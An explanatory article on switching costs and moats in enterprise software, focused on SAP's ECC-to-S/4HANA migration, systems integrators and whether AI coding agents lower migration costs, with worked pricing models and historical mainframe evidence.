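# Integration complexity as a moat in enterprise software, and whether AI coding tools threaten systems integrators

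## Enterprise platforms, systems integrators and the argument about AI

Large organisations use enterprise software to run their daily business, such as taking orders, paying suppliers, planning production and closing the accounts. A few vendors dominate the market. The best known is the German company SAP, and about three-quarters of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, run their core operations on its products. That figure comes from *System Integration as Software*, an essay by the founder of the start-up Tessera, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

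Replacing such a platform is slow, costly and risky, so customers seldom do it, and the vendor keeps customers it might otherwise lose to a rival. The same difficulty creates work for systems integrators, firms such as Accenture, Capgemini and Infosys that companies pay to install, adapt, connect and often run software made by others. AI agents can now do part of that work. Whether this hurts the vendors, the integrators, both or neither depends on what the platforms and the firms do.

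### One order through an ERP system

An ERP (enterprise resource planning) system records and controls a company's core operations, such as finance, purchasing, stock and production, in one shared database. Suppose a water utility orders 40 pumps from a manufacturer. A sales clerk enters the customer, product, quantity and delivery date. The system looks up the utility's agreed price, checks the order's value against the utility's credit limit, and checks the warehouse stock, which is 25 pumps.

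Fifteen pumps are missing, so the system creates a production order. It uses the bill of materials, the list of parts in each pump, to calculate that the factory needs 15 motors and 15 housings. It reserves the housings, which are in stock, and drafts a purchase order to the supplier for the motors. When the factory reports the pumps finished, the system reduces the stock of parts, increases the stock of pumps, and moves the matching value from one account to another. When the truck leaves, a warehouse clerk records the shipment, and the cost of 40 pumps appears in the ledger. The invoice adds revenue and a debt that the utility owes, which is cleared when the utility pays.

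Staff enter each order only once, and an auditor can trace the last ledger entry back to the first screen. But because everything is connected, a change to what counts as a "customer" can affect credit checks, delivery addresses, tax and revenue at once.

An ERP system also holds a company's rules about who may approve a purchase, what size of purchase needs a second signature and who may see salaries. Zhou and Amble (2026) call the result "accumulated institutional memory" in *Why the World Still Runs on SAP*. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in some of the start-ups they discuss. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, similarly said that customers' governance requirements and their own extensions are stored in the ERP system, as Tredger (2026) reports in *Ready or not, AI has changed the ERP landscape*.

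### Custom code, interfaces and agents

Every ERP system comes with thousands of settings that a company can use to adapt it. When the settings aren't enough, the company adds custom code to the standard platform to fit its own way of working. In SAP systems, most of this code is in ABAP, SAP's own programming language. The a16z essay gives the example of a manufacturer whose purchasing follows an unusual contract with its main suppliers. Tens of thousands of lines of ABAP carry out the terms, and nobody still at the company fully understands the code. The example is invented, but it shows why custom code is more than a technical nuisance, since the program may be the only complete record of how the company buys.

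An interface is a connection through which the ERP system exchanges data with other software, such as a web shop, a bank or a warehouse robot. Older interfaces often leave a file in a folder every night for the other system to collect. Newer ones are likely to use an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. For example, the web shop can request the number of pumps in stock through an API without having access to the underlying tables. But an API handles only the requests it was built to support. Zhou and Amble estimate that the last 30 to 40 percent of workflows have no reliable API. Employees do that work by hand, on screens.

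Code completion, an older form of AI coding help, suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. The programmer accepts or rejects them, runs the program and looks for the fault if it fails. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools to read files, write code and run tests. An agent asked to adapt an old ABAP report to a new version of SAP can find the tables the report uses, rewrite the program, run it, read the error message and try again. The programmer assigns the task and reviews the result.

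The commercial difference is large because completion makes consultants faster without replacing them, while an agent may remove the need for some of them. The a16z essay calls completion tools "autocomplete for consultants". Tessera sells agents, so it benefits from the claim that they may replace some consultants. Later sections test that claim.

Vendors also use "agent" for another kind of product. SAP unveiled more than 200 agents in spring 2026 that carry out tasks inside its own platform, according to *Agentic AI has a price*, a TechRadar column by an executive at Spinnaker Support, which maintains other vendors' software. These agents do the work of the clerk who processes the pump order, whereas the argument about integrators concerns agents that do the work of the people who set up the system.

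### What a systems integrator does

A large installation begins with design. The integrator's consultants interview the client's staff, write down how each process runs, and agree with the client which processes will follow the standard software and which need custom code. These choices determine much of the later cost, and they are partly about how the client wants to run its business. Info-Tech Research Group's *S/4HANA Migration Risk Rises When Strategic Decisions Are Left to Implementation Partners* (2026) warns against leaving such decisions to the integrator.

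The integrator's staff then choose the settings, write the custom code and build the interfaces. At the same time, someone has to match the fields in the old system to those in the new one, merge duplicate records for the same supplier, and check that the totals still agree. The team then tests the whole chain with orders like the one for 40 pumps, including awkward ones with a partial delivery, a returned item or a foreign tax rate. During testing, the client's own staff check the results and learn the new screens.

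Cutover is the short period when the company switches off the old system and starts using the new one. It is often a single weekend, because the factories have to restart on Monday. Many integrators stay on afterwards under multi-year contracts to repair faults, install updates and make the small changes the business keeps requesting.

Software vendors left so much of this work to other firms mostly because the economics differ. Another copy of a program costs its vendor almost nothing, but another installation needs another team. A vendor that installed everything itself would have to employ consultants in every country and industry, at profit margins well below those on software. Partners also bring in sales, since a firm with thousands of SAP specialists has good reason to recommend SAP. SAP keeps a consulting business of its own, but under this arrangement vendors earn their money mainly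 from licences, subscriptions and maintenance fees, while integrators earn theirs from labour.

The interests of platform vendors and systems integrators can therefore diverge. The more than 22,000 SAP customers who had not yet acquired its newest ERP product were a backlog for SAP, but in April 2024 the Gartner analyst Di Capua described them as "a big opportunity for service providers".

### The move from ECC to S/4HANA

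That backlog is the largest current test of the argument. ECC is SAP's older ERP product, and SAP wants customers to move to its successor, S/4HANA. Moving means migrating a company's data, code, interfaces and processes. It is more than an ordinary update because S/4HANA runs only on SAP's own database, HANA, and arranges much of the data in different tables, so custom code that relied on the old tables may fail.

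Forrester's *Navigate With Confidence The Migration Options For SAP ECC Customers* distinguishes three migration routes. A company can convert its existing system (a "brownfield" project), install a fresh one ("greenfield"), or carry over selected data ("bluefield"). According to the a16z essay, migration takes the largest companies three to five years and costs them $100 million to $500 million.

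SAP pushes customers to move from ECC to S/4HANA by ending support for ECC, including routine security patches and updates for new tax law. It has committed to maintaining S/4HANA until the end of 2040, much later than the end dates for ECC support.

| Period | Support for ECC | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2027 | Mainstream maintenance | Normal fee |
| 2028 to 2030 | Extended maintenance (optional) | Two percentage points more on the maintenance basis |
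| After mainstream or extended maintenance ends | Customer-specific maintenance | A narrower service |
| 2031 to 2033 | "Transition option", a cloud subscription | Only for systems of at least two terabytes that the customer has moved to SAP's private cloud edition by the end of 2030 |

The increase of two percentage points applies to the value of the licences, so a customer that pays 22 percent of that value each year would pay 24 percent, raising its bill by about a tenth. The last extension costs more. SAP set an uplift of 20 percent for customers who sign up for the private edition in 2026 and has not disclosed the uplift for those who sign up later. It also charges for a compulsory support plan. SAP designed the offer for its "largest and most complex customers", so most companies cannot count on its standard support after 2030.

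Some may doubt that SAP will hold to that, because it has extended the deadline before. The deadline was 2025, itself an extension, until SAP moved it again in early 2020. Forrester's *SAP Makes The Right Decision By Extending Support For Business Suite 7* called the 2025 date unrealistic because customers were migrating so slowly, and said SAP would probably never have risked its maintenance income by enforcing it. The 2027 and 2030 dates still stood in September 2026, when Ovations' *SAP S/4HANA migration* (2026) set them out for South African customers. A company can also drop SAP's maintenance and pay an independent firm to support ECC. The TechRadar column recommends this, and its author's employer sells the service.

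SAP does not publish customer data, as CIO Dive noted, so every count of the customers who still have to move to S/4HANA is an estimate. The latest estimate for the whole customer base, in Gartner's *SAP S/4HANA adoption reaches 39% of ECC customers by Q4 2024* (2025), is that 39 percent had licensed S/4HANA by the end of 2024. The Register's *SAP's grand cloud escape plan €2B short of the runway* gives the base as 35,000 customers, which leaves about 21,000 without a licence at that point. Gartner also projected that 17,000 would still be on ECC in 2027 and about 13,000 in 2030, according to Licenseware's *SAP ECC Conversion Before 2027 Is a License Position, Not a Slide*.

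The 39 percent that Licenseware says "had moved" had bought licences, but were not necessarily using the software. Gartner's *SAP S/4HANA is Not a “Migration” Project* (2018) reports that 8,900 customers had bought S/4HANA by mid-2018, but only 1,900 were using it in production. That gap has surely narrowed since, but the 21,000 still leaves out every company that owns a licence and has not finished moving.

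Newer surveys show more progress. In March 2026, 55 percent of respondents to SAPinsider's *ERP Migration and Transformation 2026* (2026) reported a completed S/4HANA deployment, and 36 percent were still implementing, evaluating or building a business case. SAPinsider warns that a completed deployment doesn't mean the whole transition is finished, since a large company may run several ERP systems and move them one at a time.

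The 2026 survey by DSAG, the association of German-speaking SAP users, supports this. According to longform.social, 54 percent of the companies still used ECC or its sister products somewhere, and 56 percent used S/4HANA on their own premises, so at least a tenth were running both. Constellation Research's *DSAG* reports that among companies with plans for ECC, 49 percent meant to pay for extended maintenance and finish migrating by 2030, while 37 percent meant to migrate by 2027. People who answer such surveys are probably more engaged with SAP than the average customer, so the results are a poor substitute for a count. Well over ten thousand companies probably still have much of this work ahead of them.

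### The argument in six premises

Tessera's founder and the investors at Andreessen Horowitz make versions of an argument that has become common. *SAP im Umbruch*, a 3 December 2026 article in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, raises the prospect that spending on outside IT consultants will fall drastically and that industrial firms will develop their own software. The argument depends on six premises.

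1. **Integration complexity makes leaving a platform costly.** Custom code, interfaces and undocumented habits must all work again on whatever replaces the old system. In Tredger's article a sales director at Spinnaker Support puts the cost of reversing an ERP decision at "years and very substantial sums".
2. **Much of that cost is labour that agents can do.** Tessera's founder claims that a team of six can now deliver what would once have taken sixty consultants two years.
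3. **The saving reaches the whole programme, not only the coding.** If agents finish the code in a week and the client's finance department still needs four months to test it, the programme is barely shorter.
4. **Clients, not integrators, keep the saving.** Under a time-and-materials contract the client pays for the hours worked, so fewer hours mean a smaller bill. Under a fixed-price contract the client pays an agreed sum for an agreed result, and the integrator pockets the difference, at least until the next tender.
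5. **Others can do the work.** The candidates include the client's own staff, the software vendor and new firms built around agents. The a16z essay argues that the established integrators cannot follow, because their whole business rests on billable hours.
6. **New demand does not make up the loss.** Here the essay is in some tension with the argument. It predicts that reorganisations and mergers of systems will become "things companies just do", which sounds like a great many more projects.

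The argument has two possible conclusions, which people often treat as one. The first is that the vendor's moat shrinks. A moat is a lasting feature of a business that lets it earn more than its costs without rivals competing the profit away. Here the moat is the customer's switching cost, meaning everything the customer must spend or risk to change supplier, beyond the new supplier's price. This conclusion depends on premises 1 to 4, because leaving becomes cheaper only if the saving lowers the customer's own costs. Premise 5 helps indirectly, since competition among those who do the work would force their prices down. Premise 6 has no bearing on it.

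The other conclusion is that the integrator's business shrinks. Investors use the term "AI deflation" to mean that a given piece of IT services work becomes cheaper because AI reduces the labour it needs. For total revenue to fall, agents must save labour across the programme (2 and 3), the integrators must either fail to keep the saving or lose the contract (4 or 5), and extra projects must not replace the lost revenue (6). Premise 1 is hardly necessary, because an integrator earns money from upgrades and repairs whether or not the client could easily leave the vendor.

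So either conclusion can hold without the other. If agents halved the labour of moving from ECC to S/4HANA, and clients paid half as much but all stayed with SAP, the integrators would lose revenue and SAP would not. SAP might even gain, since its customers would move sooner. Zhou and Amble expect something close to this, with start-ups displacing "bloated" integrator contracts while the old platforms mostly persist underneath.

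Suppose instead that changing vendors becomes cheap enough for companies that would never have considered it before. A manufacturer that has run on SAP for twenty years invites bids from SAP's rivals, then either wins a large discount from SAP or leaves and hires an integrator to manage the move. SAP's moat has shrunk in both cases, and if the manufacturer leaves, the integrator gains a project that would not otherwise have existed.

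## Switching costs and when they protect a vendor

The size of the discount that manufacturer could win depends on what it would cost to leave SAP. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. The investment can be equipment, software or time spent learning a product. A manufacturer's ABAP programs and its clerks' knowledge of SAP's screens both count.

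A switching cost is an expense for the customer, while a moat protects the vendor's profit. Switching costs can create a moat, but they don't always, and other things can create one too. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the manufacturer would accept an offer to move it to a rival's system overnight, free and without risk.

A company may stay with SAP after a rival's offer for reasons other than switching costs. SAP's product may simply be better. The company may also stay because so many accountants and consultants already know SAP. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. If the company has two years left on its subscription and would leave when it ends, it is staying because of the contract. If nobody at the company bothered to read the offer, the cause is inertia, although the line is blurry here because Farrell and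 Klemperer allow for psychological switching costs.

Agents that rewrite code and move data can lower the cost of migrating to another vendor, but they don't remove other reasons to stay, such as a contract or a better product. A vendor's rules on access to its data can also raise the cost of migrating again.

### Bargains first, higher prices later

Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model has two periods, two identical vendors and one customer. Neither vendor can make a binding promise in the first period about its price in the second.

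Suppose it costs either vendor 5 to serve the customer in each period, and switching costs the customer 3. In the second period, the losing vendor would lose money charging less than 5, so a customer who switched would pay at least 5 plus 3. The current vendor can therefore charge just under 8. Both vendors expect this, so in the first period they compete until the price falls to 2, which is 3 below cost. In general, with costs of *c*₁ and *c*₂ in the two periods and a switching cost of *s*, the first price is *c*₁ − *s* and the second is *c*₂ + *s*.

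The customer pays 10 in total, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost. So in this model even a very large switching cost is not a moat, because the vendor's later profit only makes up for its early discount.

Vendors usually do better than this, as *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains. They tend to focus on their existing customers rather than compete for each other's. Customers who expect to stay for years also care about future prices, so a low price today attracts fewer of them, and vendors have less reason to offer one. Most theoretical models find that switching costs raise profits on balance. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though a few laboratory experiments support this finding.

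He expects the pattern of bargains followed by high prices to be clearest where sellers negotiate with customers individually, or where existing customers buy separate products such as service. Enterprise software has both features.

The timing of AI also matters in this model. Suppose the switching cost unexpectedly falls from 3 to 1.5 after the first period. The vendor gave up 3 to win the customer and can now recover only 1.5. It can adjust for new customers by raising its first price from 2 to 3.5. An unexpected fall in switching costs therefore does the most harm to vendors with many customers they won long ago, such as SAP with its ECC customers.

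### How much an incumbent can charge

The size of the protection is easier to see over a longer period. Suppose a company runs on one vendor's ERP system, and a rival offers an equally good one for 8 million a year. Switching would cost a one-time 30 million. The company compares costs over ten years and, for simplicity, doesn't discount future costs.

Over ten years, switching to the rival would cost 110 million, made up of 80 million in fees and 30 million for the move. The company is better off staying as long as the incumbent charges less than 11 million a year. That is 3 million more than the rival's annual price of 8 million, and over ten years the difference equals the 30 million switching cost.

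If agents halve the cost of moving, from 30 million to 15 million, the total cost of leaving falls to 95 million and the incumbent's price ceiling falls to 9.5 million. The incumbent loses half its premium even if the customer never moves, so the number of customers who leave is a poor measure of a moat.

The figure is a maximum, and a good negotiator may pay less. It also depends on how far ahead the company looks. A company that looked only five years ahead would have half as long to recover the 30 million, so it would tolerate a price of up to 14 million.

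So far staying has cost nothing beyond the annual fee. Now suppose the incumbent stops supporting the old product, and the upgrade to its new one costs the customer 20 million. Staying for ten years costs ten annual fees plus 20 million, while leaving still costs 110 million. The ceiling falls to 9 million. Only the difference between the two one-off costs protects the vendor:

highest annual price = rival's annual price + (switching cost − upgrade cost) ÷ years

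| Case (all figures in millions) | Switching cost | Upgrade cost | Highest annual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade needed | 30 | 0 | 11 |
| No upgrade needed, agents halve the switching cost | 15 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Forced upgrade | 30 | 20 | 9 |
| Forced upgrade, agents halve both costs | 15 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Forced upgrade, agents halve only the upgrade cost | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Forced upgrade, agents halve only the switching cost | 15 | 20 | 7.5 |

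In the last case the incumbent would have to charge less than its rival to keep the customer.

The cost of upgrading between a vendor's own products is central for SAP, though most writing about switching costs leaves it out. Farrell and Klemperer mention in a footnote that switching costs can exist between one firm's products, but do not discuss it further. A company on ECC that wants to stay on a product with standard support has to pay for a large project whether it moves to S/4HANA or to a rival's system. Much of the work, such as cleaning the data and retesting every interface, is needed either way.

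Custom code raises the cost of staying with a vendor as well as the cost of leaving. Zhou and Amble call each customisation a "future upgrade landmine", and the same code would also complicate a move to another vendor. A heavily customised company may therefore be less captive than its switching cost alone suggests.

The move to S/4HANA therefore weakens SAP's position, but only temporarily. Once the company in the example has spent its 20 million on the upgrade, it can no longer avoid that expense by leaving, and the ceiling returns to 11 million. The customer has the most bargaining power before it commits to S/4HANA.

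SAP can ease the pressure on customers by letting them delay the upgrade. A company that pays for extended maintenance until 2030 can put off spending the 20 million, so for now it weighs the cost of leaving against a slightly higher maintenance bill. That helps explain why a vendor might tolerate slow upgrades.

### What happened with mainframes

IBM's System/360 computers and the 370 models that followed were poorly compatible with its older 1400 series, so 1400 owners faced a difficult conversion even if they stayed with IBM. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, examined what US federal agencies did in this situation.

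Greenstein used federal equipment inventories to reconstruct agencies' purchases of general-purpose mainframes from 1972 to 1983. He limited the analysis to offices that had owned systems from no more than one vendor, and estimated how the equipment on site affected which of the five largest vendors an office chose. The main sample had 559 purchases.

Federal offices tended to go back to the vendor whose system they already had, but IBM looked like an exception. In surveys of private firms, about 90 percent of IBM's customers had stayed with it, compared with 60 to 80 percent for the other vendors, but federal offices were much less loyal to IBM. Many people in the field blamed politics, believing that Jack Brooks, a congressman who oversaw computer purchasing, favoured IBM's rivals.

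Greenstein then looked at which IBM machines each office owned. The statistical model gives each vendor a score, and the office is more likely to choose a vendor with a higher score. Having a vendor's system on site added 2.84 to its score. A separate term of −3.31 cancelled this advantage for IBM, but having a 360 or 370 on site added back 2.36. Offices with a 360 or 370 returned to IBM about as often as other vendors' customers returned to theirs. Greenstein found that IBM had no incumbent advantage at offices with only older IBM machines.

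This is close to what the formula predicts. When upgrading is about as hard as leaving, being the incumbent is worth very little.

The main limitation of this evidence, which Greenstein acknowledges, is that repeat purchases may reflect satisfaction with a vendor as well as the cost of leaving it. Whether an office already had a vendor's system predicted its next purchase, but the amount it had invested in that vendor hardly did. This suggests a set-up cost that customers pay once, such as retraining staff. It fits less well with the common view that ERP customers become more captive with every program they add.

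Moving from ECC to S/4HANA is also less disruptive than the change IBM's customers faced. S/4HANA still uses ABAP, and a brownfield project converts the customer's existing system, which a rival cannot offer. SAP's advantage should shrink during the move but not disappear.

Anyone negotiating with SAP has to decide whether to count their own switching cost when comparing bids. The same question arose in federal purchasing, where agencies complained that the government's central purchasing office did not count it. Cabral and Greenstein (1990) describe the trade-off in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*. In the example above, a company that credibly promised to ignore the 30 million switching cost would force the incumbent to bid close to 8 million a year, but it would have to pay for the move if the rival still won. Cheaper migration makes that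 promise less risky to keep and therefore more credible.

### The customer's own work

A customer can be slow to switch without being captive to its vendor. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) studied the move in business computing from mainframes to client/server systems, which divide the work between desktop PCs and shared servers. The new systems were supposed to be far easier to use, and trade magazines expected customers to switch quickly.

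The data followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 percent of all such users, until 1994. By then about 60 percent of the sites had bought server hardware, on the broader of two definitions, but only about 15 percent had removed their last mainframe. (Some sites dropped out of the survey along the way, so the true shares may be a little higher.)

Bresnahan and Greenstein tested several competing explanations. If vendor lock-in were the main cause, the sites most dependent on one vendor's software should have started late and finished late. Those sites did not finish late, so they rejected lock-in as the main cause.

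A better explanation was the cost of co-invention, meaning the experiments and changes that users must make themselves before a new technology becomes valuable to them. A company had to rewrite the programs unique to it, and often had to redefine jobs and change how it dealt with suppliers. At sites with complex applications, a typical increase in the share of software written in-house lengthened the expected wait before the first server by 10 to 15 percent, compared with under 3 percent at simple sites.

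Hardware purchases are a rough guide to what a company does with its software, and these results are thirty years old. Bresnahan and Greenstein also judged that software tools on the market could not easily lower the cost of co-invention. AI coding agents can now do some of the work of rewriting peculiar programs, so the judgement needs revising for that part of co-invention, but it still seems right about redefining jobs.

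Co-invention, the work a customer does to reorganise around a new system, protects the incumbent vendor while the customer can simply keep its current system. But if the incumbent's upgrade demands the same reorganisation, that work adds equally to the switching cost and the upgrade cost. It then delays the customer's move without giving it a reason to choose the incumbent over a rival.

### Investors and the moat in 2026

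Software companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in the first week of February 2026, according to Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead*. (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that the vendor runs and customers rent.) Forrester attributes the sell-off to four fears. Companies might get their AI agents from someone other than software vendors. Charging per user might stop working once agents did the users' jobs. Start-ups might copy complex products by "vibe coding", which means having an AI model write a program from a description. Customers were struggling to manage hundreds of applications that did not communicate with one another.

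That list does not include cheaper migration. The closest item is the copying of products, which raises the fear that more rivals will appear and charge less. In the example, that fear concerns the 8 million a year, not the 30 million. The sell-off shows that investors expected lower profits from software, but it is weak evidence that switching costs had fallen and no evidence that customers were leaving. Forrester itself considered the "death of SaaS" overstated and expected the most trouble for vendors whose switching costs were already low.

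A month later, Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), writing for Andreessen Horowitz, put switching costs at the centre of the dispute. *Good news* reviews the seven kinds of lasting advantage in Hamilton Helmer's book *Seven Powers*, which include brand, scale and network effects. They conclude that switching costs are "perhaps the one moat that really is going to change", because agents can do much of the migration work. They expect pressure on older vendors that have "hostages, not customers", but no damage to the profits of the industry as a whole.

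That last claim is hard to reconcile with Klemperer's survey, where in most models lower switching costs mean lower profits. It could still hold if the market grew enough to make up for lower margins, which Immerman and Rodriguez also predict.

A more serious problem with their list is that it counts much the same thing twice, first as switching costs, which they say AI weakens, and again as "process power", which they say AI strengthens. They call process power perhaps the strongest moat of all, meaning that software stores a customer's way of working until the two become inseparable. But a customer that leaves the vendor must repeat the investment of building its way of working into a product, which makes it a switching cost by Farrell and Klemperer's definition. Whether AI weakens or strengthens this moat depends on whether agents can extract the stored process and rebuild it elsewhere.

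Zhou and Amble expect the old platforms to persist, but they also expect a new layer of AI tools to take over the user interface. SAP could keep every customer and still earn less if those customers spend their money on the AI tools instead.

In a later essay, *Is Software Losing Its Head?*, Amble (2026) separates the sources of stickiness. Agents weaken those that depend on human habit, such as salespeople knowing one product's screens by heart, but undocumented rules, connections to other systems and legal requirements remain. ERP scores highest because auditors and regulators have a direct interest in any change to the ledger. Amble estimates that AI lowers the cost of recreating the first 80 percent of such a system, but that the other 20 percent, made up of exceptions, approvals and compliance, still separates a useful product from a real replacement. If the expensive work is concentrated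 in that 20 percent, it may be optimistic to assume that the switching cost will halve.

Amble also thinks network effects have been weak in this kind of software, whereas Immerman and Rodriguez describe a strong network effect from Salesforce's add-on products and trained administrators. If Amble is right, ERP vendors have less protection left when switching costs fall.

Thomas Otter, a venture investor who used to work at SAP and sits on the board of a company that sells tools to SAP customers, argues in *Comments on A16Z's Why the World Still Runs on SAP* that Zhou and Amble underestimate ERP vendors in the short term. He says SAP handled the change from mainframes to client/server "brilliantly" and that vendors can charge for the access outside agents need. In the long term, he thinks Zhou and Amble overestimate how safe the vendors are. As agents do more of the work, a database designed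 for people typing into screens may become an obstacle. Someone could then build a much better system, just as AI makes it less risky for customers to leave the old one.

The second half of this argument requires both a better rival and cheaper migration. In the example with no forced upgrade, halving the switching cost still leaves the incumbent with a premium of 1.5 million a year. If the rival's product were also worth 2 million a year more to the customer, the incumbent would have to charge 7.5 million, half a million below the rival. Together, the two changes can remove a moat that would have survived either one alone. Otter hopes to fund such a rival but offers no evidence that one exists yet.

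### Whether cheap migration also helps incumbents

Incumbents can also use agents to upgrade their own customers more cheaply and to pursue customers locked in to other vendors. These two uses are worth different amounts to a company like SAP.

When a customer faces an upgrade, agents lower the ceiling only if they cut the switching cost by more money than the upgrade cost. If agents halve both costs in the example, the switching cost falls by 15 million and the upgrade cost by 10 million, so the ceiling drops from 9 million to 8.5 million. If they halve only the upgrade cost, the ceiling rises to 10 million.

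The second case may be closer to the present situation. Among the start-ups that Zhou and Amble list, Axiamatic sells a tool that looks for hidden problems in S/4HANA programmes, and Conduct maps code and processes for the move from ECC to S/4HANA. Both make it cheaper to stay with SAP. Start-ups have a commercial reason to begin with this upgrade, because thousands of companies need to make it, while those that leave SAP move to many different systems. For the next few years, agents could strengthen SAP's position, especially if they get customers through the upgrade before leaving becomes equally cheap.

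Winning rivals' customers is a weaker defence. Suppose the incumbent has 100 customers who each pay the full 11 million a year, and serving each one costs it 5 million a year. When the switching cost halves, the most it can charge them falls to 9.5 million, so it loses 150 million a year. It can now try to win companies that pay the rival 8 million a year. Each would need to save 15 million over ten years to cover the cost of moving, so the incumbent can charge at most 6.5 million a year, which leaves it a profit of 1.5 million per customer. It would have to win 100 new customers, as many as it already has, to make up the loss, even if the rival didn't cut its price in response.

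Before agents, the same offer would have had to be 5 million, which left no profit, so cheap migration does create a new opportunity. But vendors with few existing customers to lose money on are best placed to take it. A firm with a large customer base gains more from charging it high prices than from chasing new business, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. SAP has one of the largest bases in the industry, so it has more to lose from cheap switching than most of the rivals who might try to take its customers.

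## Integration complexity: what a migration involves and costs

In the examples so far, the cost of moving was a single number, such as 30 million. Most of that cost comes from integration complexity, the difficulty of replacing a system that a company's data, programs, other systems, controls and staff all depend on. The work has eight parts: data, custom code, interfaces, configuration, permissions and audit controls, testing, cutover, and training. The pump manufacturer, which wants to move from ECC to a new platform, would have to do all eight.

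### Data and custom code

The water utility that ordered 40 pumps also supplies the factory's water. ECC therefore has two records for it, one as a customer and one as a supplier, and their addresses and bank details may differ. S/4HANA keeps one "business partner" record for both roles, so the migration team has to find such pairs and merge them.

Departments can also disagree about what a word means. The sales team treats the utility as the customer, the warehouse treats each of the utility's twelve depots as a customer, and the finance department treats the parent company that pays the bills as the customer. The a16z essay describes dozens of overlapping systems in a typical SAP environment, with "customer" and "order" meaning different things in each. Each department's definition suits its own work, so cleaning the data doesn't remove the conflict, and someone with authority over all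 three departments has to choose. If the migration team maps the records wrongly, the new system may give each depot the utility's full credit limit, and the twelve depots together could owe twelve times what the manufacturer meant to allow.

Custom code raises a similar problem. The invented manufacturer in the a16z essay books its revenue through a custom program written for regulations that have since changed twice. Suppose the pump manufacturer has a program that holds back a tenth of the price until the utility has tested the pumps. A programmer can tell from the code what the program does, but not whether the company still needs it, because the contract clause behind it may have lapsed. The team has to decide whether to keep each program, replace it with a standard function or drop it. If the team drops a program that the company still needs, the company may book revenue too early and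 have to correct its accounts. Keeping every program means paying to move code the company no longer needs, and paying again at the next upgrade.

### Interfaces and the arithmetic of connections

Each interface has two ends, and the manufacturer may control only one of them. ECC allows product numbers of up to 18 characters and S/4HANA up to 40. A warehouse system built for the shorter numbers may cut off the longer ones and send the wrong pump. The firm that maintains the warehouse system has its own schedule and may not be free to update the system before the migration. Interface faults can also go unnoticed for days, because a system that never receives an order doesn't produce an error message.

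Suppose the manufacturer has 40 systems, including its ERP system. If each one exchanged data directly with the other 39, the company would have 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 links. (Dividing by two avoids counting each link twice.) This is an upper limit, because no real company links every pair. Payroll and the web shop, for example, have little data to exchange. A hub, a program that receives data from every system and passes it on, reduces the number of links to 40.

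For a migration, only the links that touch the ERP system matter. The team may have to rebuild 39 of them if there is no hub, but if there is a hub, it rebuilds only the connection between the hub and the ERP system.

AI agents add a second set of connections. Connecting ten agents separately to each of the 40 systems requires 400 connectors. With a common protocol, each agent and each system needs one adapter, 50 in all.

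| Arrangement | Calculation | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| 40 systems, every pair linked | 40 × 39 ÷ 2 | 780 |
| 40 systems joined through a hub | 40 | 40 |
| 10 agents and 40 systems, separate connectors | 10 × 40 | 400 |
| 10 agents and 40 systems, common protocol | 10 + 40 | 50 |

The best-known protocol of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A small program called an MCP server sits in front of a system such as the ERP. It gives any connected agent a list of available actions, for example looking up stock, and describes what each one does and what information it requires. The agent picks an action and sends a request in the standard format. According to Amble, two developments made agents practical at scale, this common interface and models that can reason well enough.

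MCP specifies how an agent requests and receives data, but not what the data mean. An agent that asks how many customers the manufacturer has might get 900 from the sales system, 4,000 from the warehouse system and 650 from finance, all in the correct format. Each action's description could state which definition of "customer" applies, but someone has to know that definition and write it down. Similarly, a hub reduces the number of connections, but the team still has to decide how a "business partner" in the new ERP system corresponds to a depot in the warehouse system.

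### Configuration, permissions and audit controls

Configuration means choosing the platform's settings. One setting determines how far a supplier's invoice may exceed the agreed price before the system blocks payment. If the limit is 20 percent, the manufacturer will overpay, and if it is zero, the system will block so many invoices over trivial differences that suppliers may stop delivering motors. Any one setting is easy to change, but there are thousands, they affect one another, and often nobody recorded the reason for the current value. In Amble's example from sales software, discounts for prestigious clients can bypass the finance department, but only at the end of a quarter. A consultant who interviews staff in the middle of a quarter could easily miss that rule.

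Permissions determine what each employee can see and do. An employee who can both create a supplier and approve payments to it could invent a supplier and pay themselves, so auditors expect companies to separate those powers. The new platform divides work into different screens and actions from the old one, so the team has to rebuild each role's permissions. With 200 roles, the team has 19,900 pairs to check for combinations that would allow fraud. It also has to avoid making permissions too narrow, which could leave warehouse staff unable to ship orders.

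Auditors also need a record of who changed what, and they need access to old transactions after the old system is shut down. The manufacturer must either move years of history to the new platform or keep the old data readable. The project team cannot make these decisions alone, because they also affect auditors and regulators.

### Testing, cutover and training

Five delivery methods, six tax treatments, four currencies and three payment terms already give 360 versions of a sales order. No team tests every combination of every variable, so it has to judge which ones matter. It also needs to know the right result in each case. It can compare the new system's results with the old one's, but some differences are deliberate improvements and others come from old errors that nobody had noticed. A system may also pass a test with a few hundred orders but become unusably slow with a few hundred thousand.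 Any faults the team misses will show up in live use, where they can affect customers and payments.

At cutover, the team has to move work that is still in progress. If the manufacturer has shipped 25 of the utility's pumps and is still building 15, the new system must show both, or the utility will receive too many pumps or too few. The weekend also leaves little time for a second attempt. There are 60 hours between six on Friday evening and six on Monday morning. If loading the data takes 40 hours and checking it takes 12, the remaining 8 are far too few to repeat a failed load. Teams therefore rehearse the cutover and agree in advance on when they will give up and restart the old system. If they went back after a few days, they would have to enter all the new orders again in the old system.

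Employees have to learn the new screens, and sometimes a different job. If the new platform moves credit checks from finance to sales, the sales clerks must learn to refuse orders, which their managers may not want them to do. Because the system posts each entry straight to the ledger, an untrained clerk's mistakes quickly become accounting errors. Staff who distrust the system may keep their own spreadsheets, and the company then has two sets of stock records.

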